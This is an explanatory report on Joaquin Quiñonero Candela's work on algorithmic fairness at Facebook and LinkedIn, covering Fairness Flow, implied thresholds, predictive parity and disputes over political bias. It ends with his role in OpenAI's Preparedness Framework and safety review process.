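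A group's false positive rate, the share of its acceptable posts that a system wrongly flags, also falls when its members post more harmless messages such as "Happy birthday!" Abusive users could exploit a rule requiring equal false negative rates by flooding the platform with obvious harassment. The system would easily catch these posts, which would lower the group's false negative rate, and the rule would then require more lenience towards the group's other posts.

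However, the team's rule of equal implied thresholds usually produces a higher false positive rate for the group with more violations, according to a footnote in the paper. Well-behaved members of that group lose a larger share of their acceptable posts because of other members' violations.

A more serious objection is that equal thresholds can hide a model that is much less informative about one group. For example, two groups of 100 patients might each have ten cancers and the same 20% threshold. In one group, the test gives 20 people a 45% risk, nine of whom have cancer, and gives everyone else a risk of about 1%. In the other, the test can't distinguish between patients, so everyone gets the average risk of 10%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same in both groups, but the doctor finds nine cancers in the first and none in the second.

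Comparing false negative rates, 10% against 100%, would expose the problem. Bakalar and colleagues list missing features and scarce training data among the causes of unfairness, and they want engineers to look for these when a measurement shows a gap, but checking thresholds alone would show no gap here. Error rates are a poor target, for the reasons the paper gives, but they are still useful for detecting problems like this one.

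### Measuring human labelers

People who label posts give only a yes or no, not a score, so the team estimated their thresholds using signal detection theory, a model of human judgement. The theory assumes that a labeler flags a post if the evidence against it exceeds a threshold $t$. The strength of this evidence follows a bell curve centred on zero for acceptable posts and one of the same width centred on $d'$ for violating posts, where $d'$ measures how easily the labeler can tell the two kinds of post apart.

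If experts relabel a sample of the posts, the labeler's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are enough to find both numbers:

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it. Adding the prevalence $\phi$, the fraction of posts that break the rules, gives the implied threshold:

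$$\text{implied threshold} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,e^{-td'+d'^2/2}}$$

Suppose labelers wrongly flag 5% of acceptable posts and miss 20% of violations, whichever group the posts come from. Then $t$ is about 1.64, $d'$ is about 2.49 and the exponential term is about 0.37. The implied threshold is 0.23 for a group in which 10% of posts break the rules and 0.40 for one in which 20% do. So despite equal error rates, the labelers are applying different standards to the two groups, acting as if a missed violation were 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful flag in the first and only 1.5 times as bad in the second.

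The labelers in this example require the same evidence against every post, yet they would count as biased even if they paid no attention to who wrote it. To bring both groups to an implied threshold of 0.23, they would have to flag posts from the group with more violations on weaker evidence, and would wrongly flag about 9% of its acceptable posts instead of 5%. This correction follows from minimising the total harm from errors, but many people would call it prejudice.

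The method partly addresses the objection about uninformative models, because $d'$ separately measures how well labelers can judge each group's posts. A low $d'$ may mean the posts are hard to judge or the labelers are careless with them, and the researchers could not yet tell which. The model also produces wrong results if many posts are truly ambiguous, since it allows for only two bell curves.

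### The dispute over political bias

The choice of definition mattered most in the argument over whether Facebook suppressed conservatives. Hao reports that RAI's documentation for Fairness Flow included a case study on the issue. According to the case study, if conservatives posted a larger share of misinformation, as judged by public consensus, a fair model should flag a larger share of their posts, and the same applied to liberals. By Hao's account, members of Joel Kaplan's policy team took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals, and they blocked models that did.

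With invented numbers, let each side write 1,000 posts, of which 100 from side A and 40 from side B are false. A detector catches 80% of the false posts and makes no wrongful flags. There are two ways to equalise its impact:

| Rule | Flags, side A | Flags, side B | False posts missed | True posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each side's misinformation | 80 | 32 | 28 | 0 |
| Equal impact, fewer flags | 32 | 32 | 76 | 0 |
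| Equal impact, more flags | 80 | 80 | 20 | 40 |

Equal impact requires either leaving up 48 false posts that the detector had caught or flagging 40 true ones. Bakalar and colleagues reject the same idea for bullying, saying it is not workable to remove an equal fraction of every group's posts regardless of what the groups do.

According to a former researcher whose work went through the policy team's reviews, the team once blocked a medical-misinformation detector because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The researcher told Hao that a version modified to satisfy the team would have had no effect on the problem. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any such pattern. He said the cases reported by the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times were "all individual instances" that the press had mischaracterised, but declined to comment on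 the record about retraining misinformation models. The account of the blocked detector rests on one anonymous source with direct experience, and Facebook neither confirmed nor specifically denied it.

Policy staff could have legitimately worried that if labelers judged conservative posts more harshly, a model would learn to do the same, and the result would still satisfy RAI's rule. A large gap in flags is a good reason to check the labels, which the signal detection method was meant to do, but it is not a good reason to force the gap to zero.

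Hao notes that many of these incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. But the company did not enforce RAI's guidance afterwards. Quiñonero Candela's principle that engineers should refer questions of fairness to policy experts offered little protection, because some of those experts at Facebook were on Kaplan's team.

### What Fairness Flow reached

Fairness Flow was software that carried out the team's measurements. According to Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), engineers supplied a model's predictions, the correct labels and each person's group. The tool reported how performance differed between groups and how confident engineers could be in the result. It could do the same for labels assigned by people. Hao writes that the tool's guidelines listed four definitions of fairness, including equal accuracy and a minimum level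 of accuracy.

The first test, in 2018, was on the algorithm that matched job seekers with employers. Quartz reported that the test compared recommendations for men and women and for people over and under 40, but Facebook did not say whether it had found bias. Facebook also named the Brookings Institution among the outside bodies it had worked with on the tool, but Brookings said it had only invited Facebook to some roundtables.

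Two years later, the civil rights auditors found that Fairness Flow was still a voluntary pilot, that some teams could not use it, and that Facebook had applied it only "a limited number of times." They wanted testing to be mandatory across the company. By March 2021 the tool was open to all product teams but still optional. Facebook said it aimed to require comprehensive fairness assessments once it had tools and procedures for more kinds of products. Instagram planned to include the tool's results in the documentation of all its models by the end of 2022. Hao found that none of the teams working directly on News Feed or ads had to use it, and that their pay still depended on engagement and growth.

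Even if the tool had been mandatory, it would have left much of Facebook unmeasured. The methods suited yes-or-no decisions, and Bakalar and colleagues write that no best practices yet existed for systems in which models combine or feed back into one another. Content ranking is such a system. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, which studies technology companies, asked Hao whether recommending extremist groups would be fair if everyone got the recommendation. In the paper's terms, that question is about the product, and comparing error rates cannot answer it.

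Race was another gap. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes lacked the data to analyse certain groups, and that platforms rarely collect or infer a user's race. But Hao reports that Facebook attached some 200 traits, including race, to each profile, and that models estimated some of them. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the estimates were too unreliable or too sensitive for RAI to use.

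Facebook announced a plan to measure race only in November 2021, two months after Quiñonero Candela had left. "We can't address what we can't measure", wrote Austin (2021) in *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*. Meta would estimate the racial make-up of groups of users from surnames and postcodes, and run voluntary surveys that kept individual answers private, which it began offering to American Instagram users in July 2022. It later used the surname method to estimate race for its housing ads system, although Bakalar and colleagues had warned that inferring such traits could multiply errors in group membership.

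Outside researchers were unimpressed by the tool. Os Keyes told VentureBeat that it was "a very standard process" and asked which experts had chosen the labels it treated as correct, since labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might disagree about what is accurate. Facebook had already conceded in its post that expert labels can contain biases. It had also called Fairness Flow a diagnostic tool that could not resolve fairness concerns by itself. That description is fair, but it doesn't answer Keyes's question about the experts.

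Mike Cook, of Queen Mary University of London, objected that a model could pass while repeating the prejudices in its data. If mostly men click on ads for technology jobs, a model that shows the ads mostly to men is predicting accurately. Under the team's framework, the people in charge of the product would decide whether ads should follow clicks at all. The 2022 settlement resolved that question for housing ads with a rule much closer to equal impact, which required the audience that saw an ad to resemble the audience eligible to see it.

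## How did Quiñonero Candela leave Facebook, and what did the work at LinkedIn and OpenAI add?

On 11 June 2021, three months after Hao's investigation appeared, Quiñonero Candela announced that he was leaving Facebook. He had left by September, according to Paul's *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade*. He gave rest and family as his reasons, writing, "I need to put my family first, not in theory, but in practice". He planned to run the household so that his wife could study and work. He had no new job, planned to spend three months mostly off the internet, and said he would consider work outside AI. His biography for an October talk at MIT Media Lab repeats the family reasons and adds that he wanted to enjoy his children before they left home.

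None of the reasons he gave for leaving supports the idea that Hao's article hastened his departure, though one might guess so from the timing. He thanked Facebook's AI leadership and wrote that RAI was "now one of the core groups in the AI org".

RAI kept that position only until June 2022, when Meta moved much of its central AI work into product teams and placed RAI in its Social Impact team, according to Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022). Pesenti, who had helped design the new structure, left that month. Meta broke up RAI in November 2023, a little over two years after Quiñonero Candela left.

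His view of ranking seems to have changed after he left. In early 2021 he had told Hao that he did not know whether algorithms had made misinformation worse. In August 2022, as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, he and four co-authors published a guide to recommendation algorithms for policymakers. The *Technology Primer* refers to "mounting evidence of their downstream harms", including the amplification of misinformation. It also calls for government regulation and external oversight alongside self-governance, and for more access to platforms' data for outside researchers. This goes further than anything he said to Hao, though he was one of five authors, and the summary attributes to "critics" the charge that the business model favours harmful content.

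He was more optimistic about the conflict between responsibility and profit. *Can we meet business goals AND attain responsible AI?*, an EqualAI podcast episode from December 2022, answers the question in its title with "we can and must". His Stackforce entry for the RAI years likewise calls the work "no zero-sum game", because more trustworthy AI almost always makes a better product for people and for the business. Hao's main examples, by contrast, were ranking changes that would have reduced Facebook's engagement. He and Hao evidently stayed in contact, since the episode notes list a live conversation between them at the Belfer Center.

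### Equal treatment at LinkedIn

Quiñonero Candela joined LinkedIn in February 2022 as a technical fellow for AI. The main public product of his work there is *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023). He is its first and corresponding author, so it reflects his own thinking better than the Facebook paper does.

Imagine a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women, for a job in which 20% of the qualified people are women. Under a principle of equality, the model should judge women's qualifications as accurately as men's and leave the list alone. A principle of equity might require more than 20 women, but then the model would have to treat candidates differently because of their gender. One model cannot follow both principles, so the framework divides the work:

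$$\text{AI fairness} = \text{equal AI treatment} + \text{product equity}$$

Engineers are responsible for the first term. Product staff pursue the second through design, for example by notifying recruiters that women are under-represented in their search and suggesting broader criteria.

Equal treatment has two tests. If a model hands out something scarce, such as a place in a list of recommended people, it has to satisfy predictive parity:

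$$Y \perp A \mid \hat{Y}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's score, $Y$ is the actual outcome and $A$ is the person's group. The formula means that once the score is known, the group gives no further information about the outcome. This is the calibration check that Facebook's team had run across India's languages, now applied to men and women. People who use a product, such as members looking at job recommendations, aren't competing for a limited resource, and the test for them is whether every group gets a minimum quality of service.

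All three definitions from his 2020 podcast interview therefore have a use. At Facebook, engineers chose among definitions with the help of guidelines and a list of questions. LinkedIn gave its engineers a default for each situation. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues repeat his earlier view that engineers should not make the political trade-offs, and under LinkedIn's procedure, unlike Facebook's, they don't have to.

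Predictive parity also suits ranking better than Facebook's implied threshold does. A ranked list has no cut-off at which to compare groups, because a small difference anywhere in the scores can change the order. LinkedIn could therefore test the kind of system that Facebook had largely not tested with Fairness Flow.

### The People Also Viewed test

The case study is People Also Viewed, a list of suggested profiles shown alongside the profile a member is reading. It was LinkedIn's second-largest source of profile views. The team found that the model scored women too low, because recommendations of women led to more new connections than recommendations of men with the same score. In an invented example, women scored at 0.20 really have a 25% chance of a connection, while men's scores are accurate. A woman at 0.20 then appears below a man at 0.22, although she is the better recommendation.

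Women made up 45% of the people recommended, so a shortage of examples was not the obvious cause of the gap. The team audited the model's inputs and found none that it thought it should remove. It then tried to close the gap without giving the model gender data, because the team's rules allow using such data only as a last resort.

| Change to the model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
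| A large set of extra inputs | 13.1% |
| Extra inputs chosen by causal analysis | 11.8% |
| Extra inputs chosen by the best selection method | 10.7% |
| Gender as an input | 2.8% |
| Scores corrected separately for women and men | 0% |

The paper's text describes the extra inputs as not reducing the gap, which is slightly too strong, since the best selection closed 2.6 points of it. But the case for using gender is still clear. The successful method leaves the model unchanged and recalibrates its scores for each group. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that using gender to treat the genders equally seems paradoxical, but they answer that equal treatment means equally accurate scores.

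In a live experiment, the correction narrowed the gap and raised clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%. This is the best evidence for his claim that responsible AI helps the business, but it comes from a favourable case. The model had been undervaluing profiles that people wanted to see, so correcting its engagement predictions ought to increase engagement. Facebook's task force on polarisation had proposed accepting lower engagement, and the LinkedIn result is little help in judging how much that would have hurt the business.

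More visibility could also bring women more harassment, so the team checked how women responded to the people who contacted them. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and replied to 30.6% of messages, down from 31.3%. They reported 4.6 requests in 100,000 as unwanted, down from 4.7. The authors concluded that the correction had no harmful side effects. That is reasonable for the typical request, but these are rates, so the number of reports would still have risen if women received over about 2% more requests. The authors also caution that the experiment did not fully separate the two groups, because the same person could have a corrected score in one viewer's list and an uncorrected score in another's.

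### What equal treatment leaves out

Predictive parity has the same weakness as equal thresholds, because a model can pass with very little data about one group. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model gives all of them scores near zero. A highly qualified member of that group then isn't shown, and the model never gets the data that would correct it.

The proposed remedy is to set aside a small share of sessions, say 5%, to show people who might be qualified but whom the model cannot yet assess. In the paper's hypothetical example, a list of 75 men and 25 women might grow to 75 men and 40 women, raising women's share to about 35% without removing any men. LinkedIn classes this as product equity, and the paper leaves the details of that strategy to future work. The paper describes accepting a test that may preserve the status quo as a "conscious choice". The division of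 labour is clearer than Facebook's, but if product staff don't do their half, engineers can meet their own standard indefinitely while the inequality remains.

Missing data limited the method too. LinkedIn had asked members to volunteer details such as race and disability, and more than 10 million had shared at least one. Yet *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), a later LinkedIn paper, reports that the company knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members. These members chose to answer, so they may not resemble the rest. Statistical corrections for this got the direction of bias right, but their estimates of its size were unreliable.

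Some deliberately blurred data is acceptable for measuring a gap, because the errors average out over a group. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues refused to use such data to correct scores, because they would knowingly give some individuals the wrong score. So LinkedIn could correct bias against women in one product, but for race it faced much the same obstacle RAI had faced at Facebook.

### Preparedness at OpenAI

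Quiñonero Candela moved to OpenAI in March 2024. His profile says he became head of Preparedness, the company's programme on severe risks from its most capable models, that same month. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, he took over in July, after OpenAI reassigned the previous head, Aleksander Mądry. SiliconANGLE (2025) also dates Mądry's reassignment to mid-2024, and reports that Lilian Weng, another senior executive, shared the oversight that followed. Quiñonero Candela most likely joined in March and took over Preparedness in July, and his profile gives the earlier date for both.

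He also chaired the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff that reviewed models before release. According to his profile, his team produced every model's system card, the safety report published with it. He led the work on the second version of OpenAI's rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, which came out on 15 April 2025, after he had left the post.

The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

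Before release, staff test a model and send the results to SAG. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also send a report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate.

RAI never had a procedure like this. Product teams at Facebook could decline to use Fairness Flow, while OpenAI required the review for every covered model. SAG also made the final decision when it was unclear whether a model was covered. OpenAI committed to publishing results for major releases, whereas Facebook had tested its job-matching algorithm without disclosing whether it found bias.

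But SAG could not stop a release. The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who may accept any remaining risk. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, so SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair for one-year terms. The weakness already existed in February, when OpenAI (2025) described SAG as a body "making recommendations to leadership".

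OpenAI's board is the strongest check. One of its committees can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. RAI had no known counterpart. Quiñonero Candela had gone from offering advice that teams could ignore to running a review that teams had to undergo, but his superiors could still overrule it. At OpenAI, the power to stop projects, which SAIL's members had hoped for in 2018, belonged to the chief executive and the board.

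The new framework also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, a change that Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put in its headline. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed solutions across society. It would handle manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Similarly, misinformation at Facebook was the job of teams other than Quiñonero Candela's, though OpenAI at least published its criteria for excluding persuasion.

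Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He pointed to its abandoned promise to test versions of models given extra training in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The day before the framework came out, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. A mandatory review applies only to models that the company counts as covered.

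### From Preparedness to an internship

In mid-April 2025, Quiñonero Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on an OpenAI team working on healthcare. He explained that he had last contributed code eleven years earlier and that management had taken him further and further from hands-on work. Obsolete criticised OpenAI for making no announcement when the person responsible for catastrophic risks stepped down, and noted that the company had made none about Mądry either.

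A spokesperson replied that Quiñonero Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework and would probably remain involved in some capacity. OpenAI had put safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had by then led for two months, and had spread the Preparedness work across several teams. The spokesperson did not explain why the public had to learn of the change from Quiñonero Candela's LinkedIn page.

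During the internship he contributed to HealthBench, a test of how well language models handle conversations about health. According to his profile, he became head of recruiting in June 2025, and OpenAI introduced him publicly in that role in July. He says hiring capacity doubled in about six months.

In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a new head of Preparedness at a salary of $550,000 plus equity. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro for the job, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* reports that Scandinaro had worked at Anthropic, a rival AI company, until February 2026.

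That same month, Quiñonero Candela left recruiting to join OpenAI as a member of technical staff. He still held this post in May 2026, the date of the latest available record, but whether he was there in late 2026 is unconfirmed. Stackforce labels him "CEO" at the top of the same page, probably by mistake, since the label matches none of the jobs listed below it and his own summary describes "a hands-on technical role".
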